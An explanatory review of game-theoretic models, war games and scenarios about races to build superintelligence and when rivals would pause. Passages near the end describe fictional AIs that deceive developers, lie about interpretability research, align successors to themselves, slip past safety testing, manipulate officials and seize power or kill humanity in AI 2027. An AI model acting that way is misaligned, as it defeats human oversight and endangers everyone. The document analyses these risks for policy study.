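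### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead rival states to pause the development of superintelligence. Their preprint has not undergone peer review. The model has two states and four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does.
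- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is the harm to both states if the winner loses control. Each then gets −*C*.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, determines how much luck matters.

Each state either pauses, which removes all risk from its own project, or races. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster. Racing also makes a state more likely to win. If the states are equally capable and *σ* is 0.1, a state that races while its rival pauses wins about 82% of the time.

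The table gives one state's payoffs when capabilities are equal and the winner takes everything (*W* = 1).

| This state | Its rival | Payoff if *C* = 1 | Payoff if *C* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.43 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.33 |

When *C* is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does. When *C* is 5, the states are in a trust game.

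Two thresholds determine which game the states are in. Let *r* be the risk from racing (here 0.15), let *B* = *r*/*σ*, and let *L* be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. A state pauses in response to a pause if

*C* > (*W*/*r*)(1 − exp(−*B*))*L* − 1

and pauses even against a racing rival if

*C* > ((1 − *r*)*W*/*r*)(exp(*B*) − 1)*L* − 1.

For the equal states above, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Combining both states' thresholds produces four possible "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, there are two equilibria, one where both race and one where both pause. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, only the leader pauses, and the laggard uses the pause to catch up.

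Subversion needs a gap in capability. If the leader is ahead by Δ = 0.2 and nothing else changes, both states race when *C* is below about 1.4, only the leader pauses between 1.4 and 3.6, and both pause above 3.6. A lead can therefore make a joint pause easier or harder to achieve. When *C* is 5, equal states need to trust each other before they will pause, but with this gap both pause without that trust. When *C* is 3, equal states could agree to pause, but with this gap the laggard would refuse. Nobody knows how to convert the real American lead of several months into a value of Δ.

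The thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions, as the same formulas show for equally capable states:

| Change from the first case | Both race | Trust game | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage is 0.7 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| Uncertainty is 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| Risk from racing is 5% | below 2.9 | 2.9 to 5.2 | above 5.2 |

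Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest, with over 2,700 respondents, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But those answers concern advanced AI in general and don't compare racing with pausing. The model also uses the same number for the risk a state takes and the speed it gains. Lowering the risk to 5% therefore makes racing less dangerous but also less advantageous, which is why a guaranteed pause is easier to reach in the last row.

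A bigger problem is that a "pause" in this model resembles slow, perfectly safe development more than a moratorium. When both states pause, one of them still wins the race, and does so with no risk. A state would value a pause less if it expected the pause to end in a dangerous race a few years later, or never to produce superintelligence.

The preprint argues that governments increasingly see *C* as high, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes since 2023. These are evidence of growing concern, but founding a safety institute is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a race, so a government could do it and still be well below the threshold for pausing.

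### How much is winning worth?

Roussel and colleagues' cost of disaster, *C*, combines with the winner's advantage, *W*, into a single ratio, *W*/(1 + *C*), which is the same as enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The ratio is a state's loss if its rival wins divided by its loss in a disaster, with both losses measured relative to winning the race itself. With equal capabilities and the original assumptions, both states race if the ratio is above about 39%, both pause if it is below about 10%, and they are in a trust game if it is in between.

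A government may prefer racing even if it thinks losing the race is only half as bad as a disaster. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seems unacceptable.

Many people do think it would be unacceptable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that superintelligence would be decisive economically and militarily, and that the free world's survival would be at stake. He also called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful", in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. The same year, a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme to build AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

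Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that this makes racing self-defeating for three reasons. If China expected an American project to make its nuclear deterrent useless, it would have a strong reason to attack the project before completion. Any system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be extremely dangerous if its owner lost control. Even if the owner kept control, the few people in charge could gain enough power to end democracy at home.

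They add that a gradual improvement in military power wouldn't be decisive, because rivals would have time to catch up or intervene. A decisive advantage would have to come from a sudden leap, which is when keeping control would be hardest. They therefore think the rivals face a trust game.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. They concede that racing might be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible, partly because a state that chooses to race makes its opponent more likely to race too.

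Together these papers pose a dilemma for advocates of racing, because pursuing a decisive advantage invites war and catastrophe, while losing is tolerable if the advantage isn't decisive. But an advantage could be worth racing for without being large enough to provoke an attack. A state might want ten years of economic dominance, and a company might just want most of the market. Katzke and Futerman's argument about war is weak in those cases, although the danger of losing control remains.

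*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, the risk of catastrophe affects every player's payoff equally, so it cancels out of the decision whether to wait, and players race however bad the catastrophe would be. This is correct if one player's restraint makes no difference to the risk. If restraint lowers the risk even slightly, a bad enough catastrophe gives a selfish player a reason to hold back. The dispute is therefore partly about how much a state can reduce the risk by stopping alone, and not only about how much it would lose.

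The case against racing is strongest when two states both take loss of control seriously and can see what the other is doing. It is much weaker if one government doubts the danger, as in the earlier two-player example.

### What a single choice leaves out

In a one-choice model, nobody can respond to a rival's actions. A state can't start cautiously and speed up only if the other side cheats, and it can't punish a broken promise. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper, instead lets two firms adjust their speed continuously, so each can respond to the other.

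The model also leaves out the possibility of falling behind during the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that being behind led to less safe choices in a laboratory version of the race. The same paper calculates that, in a game where the only strategies are always being safe and always being unsafe, both are equilibria when the maximum risk of disaster is between about 52% and 92%. A pair that could have stayed safe might still end up racing after one of them has a run of bad luck.

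Most of these models also end when somebody wins, but the loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence, perhaps with fewer precautions. And a state isn't a single player. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years, which can make a short-term gain more attractive than a policy that would serve the country better over decades.

Finally, the models usually fix in advance how much speed developers must give up for a given level of safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose how much safety to provide, but no researcher can discover a way to provide it with less delay. Such a discovery could let developers take more precautions without slowing down, or lead them to go faster because the work had become less dangerous.

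## How is a race modelled as it unfolds over time?

Racers can show more restraint when they can watch and respond to one another, though how much more depends on what each side can see and how soon it can react.

### Racing against a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any moment. Speed runs from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a company's capability is its speed added up over time. If time is measured in years, a company that races for two years gains two units of capability, and one that goes at half speed for two years gains one.

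Safety is modelled separately, as a threshold that represents the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions. It rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. As long as the more capable company stays at or below the threshold, there is no risk of disaster. Once it goes above, both companies face a shared hazard, which may grow with the distance. A disaster ends both companies' profits for good. If the companies pause above the threshold, the hazard remains until the threshold catches up with the capability of the existing system.

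Before any disaster, a company with capability *A₁* whose rival has capability *A₂* earns profits at the rate exp(*αA₁* − *βA₂*), where *α* measures how strongly its own progress raises its profits and *β* how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both earn more when they advance together. The leader's only advantage is the extra profit from being ahead, because the model has no final prize.

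Suppose the companies start level, exactly at the threshold, and the hazard is a constant *λ* anywhere above it. If both race, their profits grow at the rate *α* − *β*, but a disaster could end them at any time. If both pace, meaning that they advance at speed *g* and never cross the threshold, profits grow more slowly, at *g*(*α* − *β*), and there is no hazard. With future profits discounted at a rate *r*, the two paths are worth these multiples of the starting yearly profit:

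- Both race: 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)
- Both pace: 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the companies give up by pacing. If *g* is 0.5 and *α* − *β* is 0.10, it equals 0.05, so both companies do better by pacing once the hazard reaches 5% a year.

Above the cutoff, both companies prefer joint pacing, and it can be an equilibrium because they can see each other and respond at once. If one starts racing, the other does the same before a lead can open up, so the first gets only the value of joint racing, which is lower than that of joint pacing. Without this threat, the shared preference might not be enough, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where both sides prefer mutual restraint but neither practises it. Below the cutoff, the threat is useless because joint racing is worth more than joint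 pacing, and a company that races forever gets at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does.

Racing can also be an equilibrium. Suppose a company is slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what. The leader could slow to speed *g*, which would hold the frontier at the threshold and remove the hazard until the rival caught up. But its profit growth would fall by (1 − *g*)*α*, more than if both companies slowed, because the rival's progress would still reduce its profits. Slowing alone is worthwhile only if *λ* is greater than (1 − *g*)*α*.

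There are therefore two cutoffs. The table uses values invented for illustration (*α* = 0.30, *β* = 0.20, *r* = 0.15 and *g* = 0.5), which give cutoffs of 5% and 15% a year.

| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Racing only |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | 4.0 | 10 | Pacing, but not perpetual racing |

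The middle case is a trust game, and it exists because each company's progress hurts the other. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh with different numbers, a company with a small lead considers pacing until its rival catches up. If it expects the rival to keep racing after that, slowing down is worth 0.3396 times its starting profit and racing throughout is worth 0.3448, so it races. If it expects the rival to pace once they are level, it slows down.

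Pacing also depends on where the companies start. Suppose the hazard is 10%, as in the middle row, and two equal companies are already above the threshold. They would have to pause until safety caught up, with flat profits and the hazard still present. By the paper's formulas, pausing is worthwhile only if the wait is shorter than about 3.2 years; otherwise, both keep racing. Companies that would have accepted pacing early in a race may therefore refuse it later, even though they are in more danger.

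The outcome the companies prefer isn't always the safest. With the numbers in the middle row, both could earn more than by pacing if they took turns at risky development, each holding back during the other's turn.

### What secrecy does

So far we have assumed that each company knows exactly how capable its rival is. In practice, companies use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. With this lag, a company that secretly starts racing builds a lead before its rival responds, and the lead lasts because the rival can't close it even at full speed.

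The formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can be sustained. With the table's numbers, this is about six months when the hazard is 5.5% a year, one year at 6%, and nearly six years at 10%. At 20%, pacing can be sustained with any lag. So secrecy is most damaging when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Joint racing is an equilibrium whatever the lag.

This supports letting outside evaluators track companies' unreleased models. When competitors can react to each other, openness makes a promise to slow down believable, although it could make close rivals more reckless in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, where each competitor chooses only once.

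*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, models companies that can stop but never restart. When the risk is high relative to profits, each wants to stop only if its rival stops. If they can't observe each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each carries on hoping the other will give up first. This suggests that a pause either side can end may be easier to agree on than a permanent halt, since a company can punish cheating by restarting.

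*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that everyone knows where the safety threshold is, which is probably its biggest simplification. If two companies disagree about what is safe, one may believe it is pacing while the other thinks it is cheating and starts to race. The companies in the model also count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. If they cared about everyone else's losses too, pacing would be easier to sustain.

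### The value of a month

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* doesn't estimate how much time pacing would gain. Gan (2026) attempts this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* for three companies going through the takeoff period, the time from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. Each company puts 5% of its compute into safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between customers and capability research, keeping the same division throughout. Compute doubles every six months whatever the companies do, and by the end of the period better AI has made research ten times as productive.

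In this model, keeping a system of a given capability in use carries some risk every month, and each step in training a more capable one also carries some risk. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both risks. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%.

Delay therefore has two opposing effects. Safety researchers know more when each new capability arrives, but the companies also spend longer with systems that could already cause a disaster. Gan calls the net benefit of one more month of delay the value of a month, and measures it as a reduction in cumulative hazard *H*, where the chance of a disaster during the whole period is 1 − exp(−*H*). At racing speed, an extra month lowers *H* by about 0.108 through added knowledge and raises it by about 0.026 through added exposure, a net reduction of roughly 0.083 after rounding. If all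 three companies took one month longer, the risk would fall from 75% to about 73%.

Whether a company accepts that month depends on what it would lose by arriving later. At a discount rate *r* of 0.25% a month, waiting for its profits costs a little. Losing ground to rivals costs far more. Each month's head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the commercial prize against any one rival by exp(*κ*), where *κ* is 0.075, so a lead of a year multiplies them by about 2.5. The prize makes up a fraction *π* of everything the companies stand to gain, which Gan sets at one half. With *N* companies, a month's delay costs the one that delays

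*r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*,

or 2.75% of its expected payoff when there are three.

But its own systems produce only a third of the industry's hazard, so its delay buys only a third of the safety that everyone would get if all three delayed. It slows down only if the full value of a month is three times its cost. In general the hurdle is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

which here is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, all the companies slow together. Nobody falls behind, and all of the hazard counts, so the hurdle is just *r*, or 0.25%. A racing company therefore needs 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as the three would need if they decided jointly.

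### How much slower would a common rule be?

As companies slow down, they have less risk left to remove, so each extra month of delay is worth less. They stop slowing down when the value of another month falls to the hurdle, the minimum that justifies further delay.

| Case | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
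| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from elsewhere, assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and chose *κ* to produce that share. The 8.3% hurdle follows from that choice, so it isn't independent evidence of how strong competition is. The other rows show what the assumptions imply when the rules or the number of companies change.

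After 69 months of doubling every six months, compute would have grown almost 3,000-fold, so even a research share of 0.06% would be more than a company's entire supply at the start. The drop to 6% therefore depends on nearly six years of restraint, while the compute that could be used to break that restraint keeps growing.

A rule limited to 12 months' delay looks more achievable, but it leaves a 47% risk. That figure may understate how much a year's delay could help, because the companies in Gan's model can't save their delay for later, when it would help more. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, points out that holding research compute to a constant share gains most of the extra time early, when capability is low. Extra time is more useful late in the takeoff period, when moving fast is most dangerous and AI could help most with safety research.

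Gan also separates the winner's advantage from the shared hazard. If speed had no effect on who won the prize, but each company still ignored the danger it imposed on the others, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. If each company counted the whole hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33%. These reductions overlap, because ignoring two thirds of the hazard makes every reason to hurry three times as strong. Averaged over both orders of removal, the winner's advantage, which sharing the prize would remove, accounts for about 65% of the difference between racing and a common rule, but only 44% if the risk from racing is 25% instead of 75%.

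### More companies, one careful company and open research

The hurdle rises with the number of companies, from 5.0% a month with two to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Each new company is another rival that could win the prize, and it reduces the share of the total hazard that any one company causes. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by dividing fixed resources among more companies, whereas in Gan's model each company brings its own compute. The table assumes that the total hazard at a given speed doesn't grow with the number of companies. If each new company adds hazard of its own, companies may slow down in response, but the overall risk still rises in the cases that Gan calculated.

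Restraint by one company lowers the risk, though much less than a common rule would. If one company cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. Most of that fall comes directly from the careful company, which was causing a third of the hazard. Even if its rivals didn't respond, the risk would drop to about 61%. Rivals could also respond by speeding up. Gan's numbers are right at the boundary, and if the prize were a smaller part of what the companies stand to gain, a slight slowdown by one would have this effect on the others.

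Gan's model may overstate the value of one company's restraint because it assumes that each of the three companies causes exactly a third of the hazard. If two racing companies are nearly as dangerous as three, one company's restraint is worth less than Gan calculates. The model may also understate how well a voluntary pledge to go slowly would hold. Gan concludes that the pledge would collapse because each company would gain by breaking it, but companies in the model choose a research share once and can't respond to cheating. Fudenberg and Koh show that the same kind of promise can hold when companies see each other's progress and respond. Gan also expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety without limiting speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

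Complete openness would also slow the companies to the same pace as a common rule would. If every company published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from one shared frontier and none could get ahead, so they would have no reason to race for the prize. Each company's research would also raise the hazard and bring forward the rewards for everybody in the same proportion, so what is best for one company would be best for all of them.

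Few real releases come close to this. A company that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to hurry that research. Published findings would also reach foreign competitors and anyone who wanted to misuse them. The model leaves out both foreign competitors and misuse, and its only disaster is developers losing control of their own AI. The result is therefore a poor argument for publishing everything today, but it does show that companies race for a lead they can keep to themselves.

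### Where the 18 months and the 75% come from

The figures for racing come from the article by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group proposes that outside assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government cap it. To illustrate, it supposes that there are three leading companies and that assessors expect takeoff to last 1.5 years at full speed, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The cap would reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

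Gan also uses the 40% figure to estimate how quickly safety knowledge grows, treating it as the risk left after a 12-month pause. That is a large assumption, since the original figure described a system of audits and caps. It matters because the model's case for delay rests entirely on what researchers learn in the extra time. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

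Other assumptions give different results:

- With a takeoff period of 36 months at full speed, a common rule would stretch it to 84 months and reduce the risk to 4%.
- With a 25% risk at full speed, a common rule reduces it to about 4%, a gain of 21 points instead of 69.
- With a takeoff period shorter than about 13 months, no value of *κ* makes companies settle on a 50% research share. The AI Futures Project's own median forecasts run from nine to 18 months, so this case is well within range.
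- With a full-speed risk below about 12%, no value of *κ* works either, because impatience and the shared hazard alone push companies past 50%.

Surveys of AI researchers put the median risk at 5% to 10%. A headlong takeoff should be more dangerous than AI in general, but a reader who agrees with the median researcher can't adopt any of the figures in the table.

The paper is a preprint by a single author, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and then checked the output. A common rule in the model maximises the companies' earnings and leaves out everyone else's losses, so it isn't necessarily the best rule for society. The finding that separate companies race faster than they would jointly choose holds under most of these changes, but the specific figures for months and percentages don't deserve much confidence.

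### When a rival is about to deploy

Restraint looks much less likely in a model of the last moments of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two states that are close to deploying AGI. Each decides whether to deploy first or let the other do so. The first to deploy takes most or all of the benefit, but a disaster harms both equally.

Suppose a state spends 10 to deploy an AI, which has an 80% chance of going well and a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which each state loses 100. If it goes well, the AI is worth 20 to the state that deployed first and nothing to the other. Deploying first then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −14, while letting the rival go first has an expected payoff of −0.2 × 100 = −20. So each state rushes to deploy, even though it expects to end up worse off. If each state would lose 1,000 in a disaster instead,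 the payoffs become −194 and −200, and deploying first is still better by 6.

With the original numbers, a state wants to go first whenever the AI is worth more than 12.5, but expects to gain from deployment only above 37.5. The paper calls the range in between the "suicide region". Raising the harm from a disaster to 1,000 widens the region to between 12.5 and 262.5, so the rush to deploy is irrational in more cases.

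The calculation has no option in which both states wait. The model assumes that AI becomes safer the longer researchers work on it, but it compares going first and going second at the same date, so the benefit of waiting doesn't affect the decision. This is reasonable if the rival will deploy tomorrow regardless, but it poorly describes a race with years to run, where Fudenberg and Koh's companies can hold each other back. The paper says that it covers a race already under way, in which each side takes its rival's acceleration for granted. The two models are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that an agreement has to take hold before either side thinks the other is about to finish.

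The paper's result about mistrust is harder to dismiss. Suppose a state believes its own AI has an 80% chance of going well and its rival's only 70%. If a disaster means a loss of 100, going first seems to prevent an expected loss of 10. This cancels the cost of deployment, so the state will deploy even an AI worth almost nothing. Greater fear of disaster makes the state more eager to deploy first. Several heads of AI companies have given similar reasons for competing. If each side thinks it is the more careful one, both can race out of a sincere concern for safety.

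The region would close if the loser were guaranteed a share of the benefits (40% with the original numbers), or if each developer had to deposit a sum that it would forfeit by deploying without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to equal the loss to both states from a disaster, and by the paper's own account nobody could pay that much if the disaster were truly global. Letting the states observe each other would calm them while both were far from deployment, but near the end, a state that could see it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe system.

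### The laggard's gamble

A state in that position doesn't always gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. Two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by luck. At each stage, each state can wait, deploy a more capable version, or deploy a safer one. Deploying the more capable version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival too.

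A laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or too far behind to have much chance of winning, doesn't use a risky version unless it catches up. The race is then safer when there is a gap between the states than when they are close. If the laggard is very hostile and near enough to win by sacrificing safety, it uses a risky version. In that case, the danger falls if it catches up, because it no longer needs to be reckless to have a chance. Stafford and colleagues give the example that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Russia might.

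The leader can make matters worse by deploying early if it expects the laggard to try something reckless, both to win and to stop the attempt. In this model, more hostility never makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues found the same for races in which each side chooses only once. The paper is a preliminary draft and has no numbers fitted to AI, so it can't show which kind of laggard China would be.

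That makes the effect of a longer American lead hard to predict. Tighter chip rules might leave Chinese developers so far behind that cutting corners would no longer give them a chance of winning. But if the lead is seven or nine months, a government that dreads losing may think it could still win by cutting corners.

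## What do war games and written scenarios show that equations leave out?

A formula can show when a trailing state would gain by gambling on an unsafe system, but not whether the state's officials would see the situation that way, agree among themselves or think of another move. Researchers explore those questions with war games and written scenarios. In a war game, people play the governments and companies and respond to one another's moves. In a written scenario, writers set out a course of events and check whether each step plausibly follows from the last.

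### What goes into a game

In a war game, each player gets a role, such as president or head of an AI company, with its own goals and resources, such as money or compute. The rules determine how much capability or safety players gain by using these resources, often with some luck involved. Players may also try things that the rules don't mention, like a blockade or a leak to the press, and an umpire decides what happens.

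A war game's useful output is a record of what the players did and why. The share of games that end in disaster is much less useful because it depends so heavily on the probabilities the designer chose. Suppose the rules give a careless winner a 50% chance of causing a disaster and a careful winner a 10% chance. If careless teams win 80% of games, about 42% of games should end in disaster. If the designer had chosen 20% instead of 50%, the same play would have produced 18%. Only the 80% comes from the players, and it describes how those people behaved when nothing real was at stake.

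### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a board game about the AI race. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it typically has four teams, representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of its creators, told Axios that much shorter versions don't work, and the designers learn more from games played in person than online.

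*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. In these games, races were destabilising, corporate and national interests were hard to reconcile, and international cooperation was crucial for reducing the risk of catastrophe. Players reached international agreements but repeatedly had trouble keeping them intact.

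Cybersecurity, which most race models ignore, was also critical in the games. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the capability gap between two states is fixed in advance and helps determine whether they pause. But the trailing state can close much of the gap at once by stealing the leader's AI model, so a leader with poor security may have less time to spend on safety than its benchmark scores suggest. Unexpected crises changed the course of the games too, and a model with a fixed risk per month can't represent a crisis that changes what the players want.

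The facilitators' experience is good evidence of how agreements come under strain in the game, but not of how often real states would race or cooperate. A facilitator who already thinks cooperation is essential may also unintentionally rule in ways that make it so in the game.

### Officials who disagree about the prize

In a war game, a president's advisers may disagree about how large the winner's advantage would be, whereas an equation uses a single estimate for each state.

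RAND has run the largest set of exercises described here. Girven, who writes for its Geopolitics of AGI programme, reported 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios within about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. Each exercise lasts two hours, so runs averaged 13 or 14 players. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations. Girven says they are meant to improve preparedness rather than to predict events.

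*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario closest to a race. In six runs, players advised an American president. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had already crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked the government for help.

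The players had to decide whether to believe either claim. Many wanted more investment and looser energy regulation, and some ideas involved giving companies access to classified data. Predd and colleagues found that players' views of the winner's advantage affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or obstruct China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

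This is the same trade-off as in the equations, between the value of winning and the harm from a disaster, but here officials in the same government disagree about it. A change of president or national security adviser could therefore change which game a country is playing, even if the technology and the rival country stay the same. Players who expected AGI to give a lasting lead also wanted a response so fast that it would bypass the government's normal decision-making, which would leave less time for anyone to challenge that expectation.

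The exercise shows that news of a rival's progress can create pressure to accelerate before anyone has confirmed the report. It can't show whether the two countries would have reached a deal, because China's programme was scripted.

Other exercises start with an accident or an attack. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of an exercise in which a simulated National Security Council had to respond to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. After ten exercises on AI and biological threats with 119 participants, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, proposed better monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread and earlier warning of outbreaks.

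Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Groups of 15 to 20 played a cabinet whose government had backed FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. In the exercises, international cooperation was necessary, but negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. Even the weakest form of coordination, a channel for reporting incidents, may be of little use unless states set it up beforehand.

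### When only one government wants to stop

Two games run by the AI Futures Project differed mainly in which government was worried about AI. One resembled the group's Plan A, in which an unusually worried and competent American government leads an international agreement to pause. The humans won that game easily. In the other, China was worried and competent, and wanted to avoid both an AI takeover and American dominance. The American companies and government behaved roughly as the players expected they would in real life, and the AIs won easily.

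Bargaining power explains much of the difference. If talks failed in the first game, the United States could return to a race it would probably win, though at some risk of an AI takeover, so China was willing to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. Even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support a Chinese counterproposal, because they were afraid of opposing Washington. In the second game, China had little to offer an American side that was ahead and didn't care about the risk of a takeover.

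In the earlier two-developer example, one confident government could force a worried one to race. These games suggest that it also matters which government is confident, because a worried government can offer to give up its lead if it has one, but has less to trade if it is behind. The second game began only about nine months before superintelligence, though, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought China could have done better by pressing for a deal earlier and more boldly.

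In one scenario, conventional missile strikes destroyed data centres and much of the world's compute. Taiwan makes most of the new supply, so each month of its production became a larger share of what remained, and control of the island mattered even more. An attack meant to slow a race could therefore give the rivals another reason to fight, an effect that a simple payoff table would miss.

Players also took the roles of the AIs, whose randomly drawn goals could be aligned, misaligned or mixed. In the second game, the AI wanted power but respected some ethical limits. The American companies mostly tested for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway, so they missed the problem. The AIs gained influence largely by advising people and exploiting the conflicts between them. Real AIs may be much less persuasive than a person pretending to be one, and each result comes from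 a single game. Even so, the games illustrate a way safety work can fail that is missing from a model where a developer only chooses how much of it to do.

### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows an invented American company called OpenBrain. According to TBPN Digest's summary, *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), OpenBrain's AI agents automate coding and then AI research, so each generation helps build the next one faster. China, short of compute, concentrates its new chips in a single development zone. In the story, neither country can stop without losing to the other.

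By 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain's AI has become misaligned. It lies about the results of research into how AI systems work internally, and begins aligning its successor with itself instead of with the company. After a memo about the danger leaks, a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using the system, and the story splits into branches based on that choice.

In the race ending, the committee carries on because China is only months behind. The AI builds its successor, gains the government's trust and spreads through the economy and the armed forces. It then makes a sham peace with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

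In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts the system and brings in outside researchers. They replace it with AIs whose reasoning people can read, while the government combines the leading companies' compute to preserve the American lead. Alignment succeeds, and the United States later reaches a settlement with China. Humanity survives, but a small committee holds enormous power. The scenario doesn't present this ending as a recommendation.

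The race path goes wrong before the committee votes, because OpenBrain has been relying on an AI to do the safety research that would reveal whether that AI is trustworthy. By the time people suspect deception, they have few independent ways to check and a rival close behind. This is a specific version of the objection to having AI do alignment research. It suggests keeping human researchers and older, better-understood systems able to check the work.

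In the slowdown ending, the decisive restraint comes from one side that uses its lead for safety work. The settlement with China comes later, so the ending doesn't show international coordination preventing a race. One side's restraint is enough only because alignment takes months in this ending, roughly the time that Greenblatt thought a leading company could gain from its own lead.

### Four trajectories and where they fail

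*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's technical governance team, compares four responses to advanced AI. In a global halt, states first build the means to stop dangerous development and later use them. In a US national project, the government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. A light-touch approach leaves development mostly to companies, as today. In the fourth response, states slow one another down by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

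The agenda rates each path on four dangers. "Lock-in" here means harmful values or institutions become permanent, as under a stable world dictatorship. The last column lists the weakest step in each path.

| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in | Where it most easily goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium | States never agree, or have no plan for ending the halt |
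| US national project | High | Low | High | High | The race leaves too little time for alignment, or provokes a war |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium | Companies release models that help people build weapons |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium | States can no longer see or reach one another's projects |

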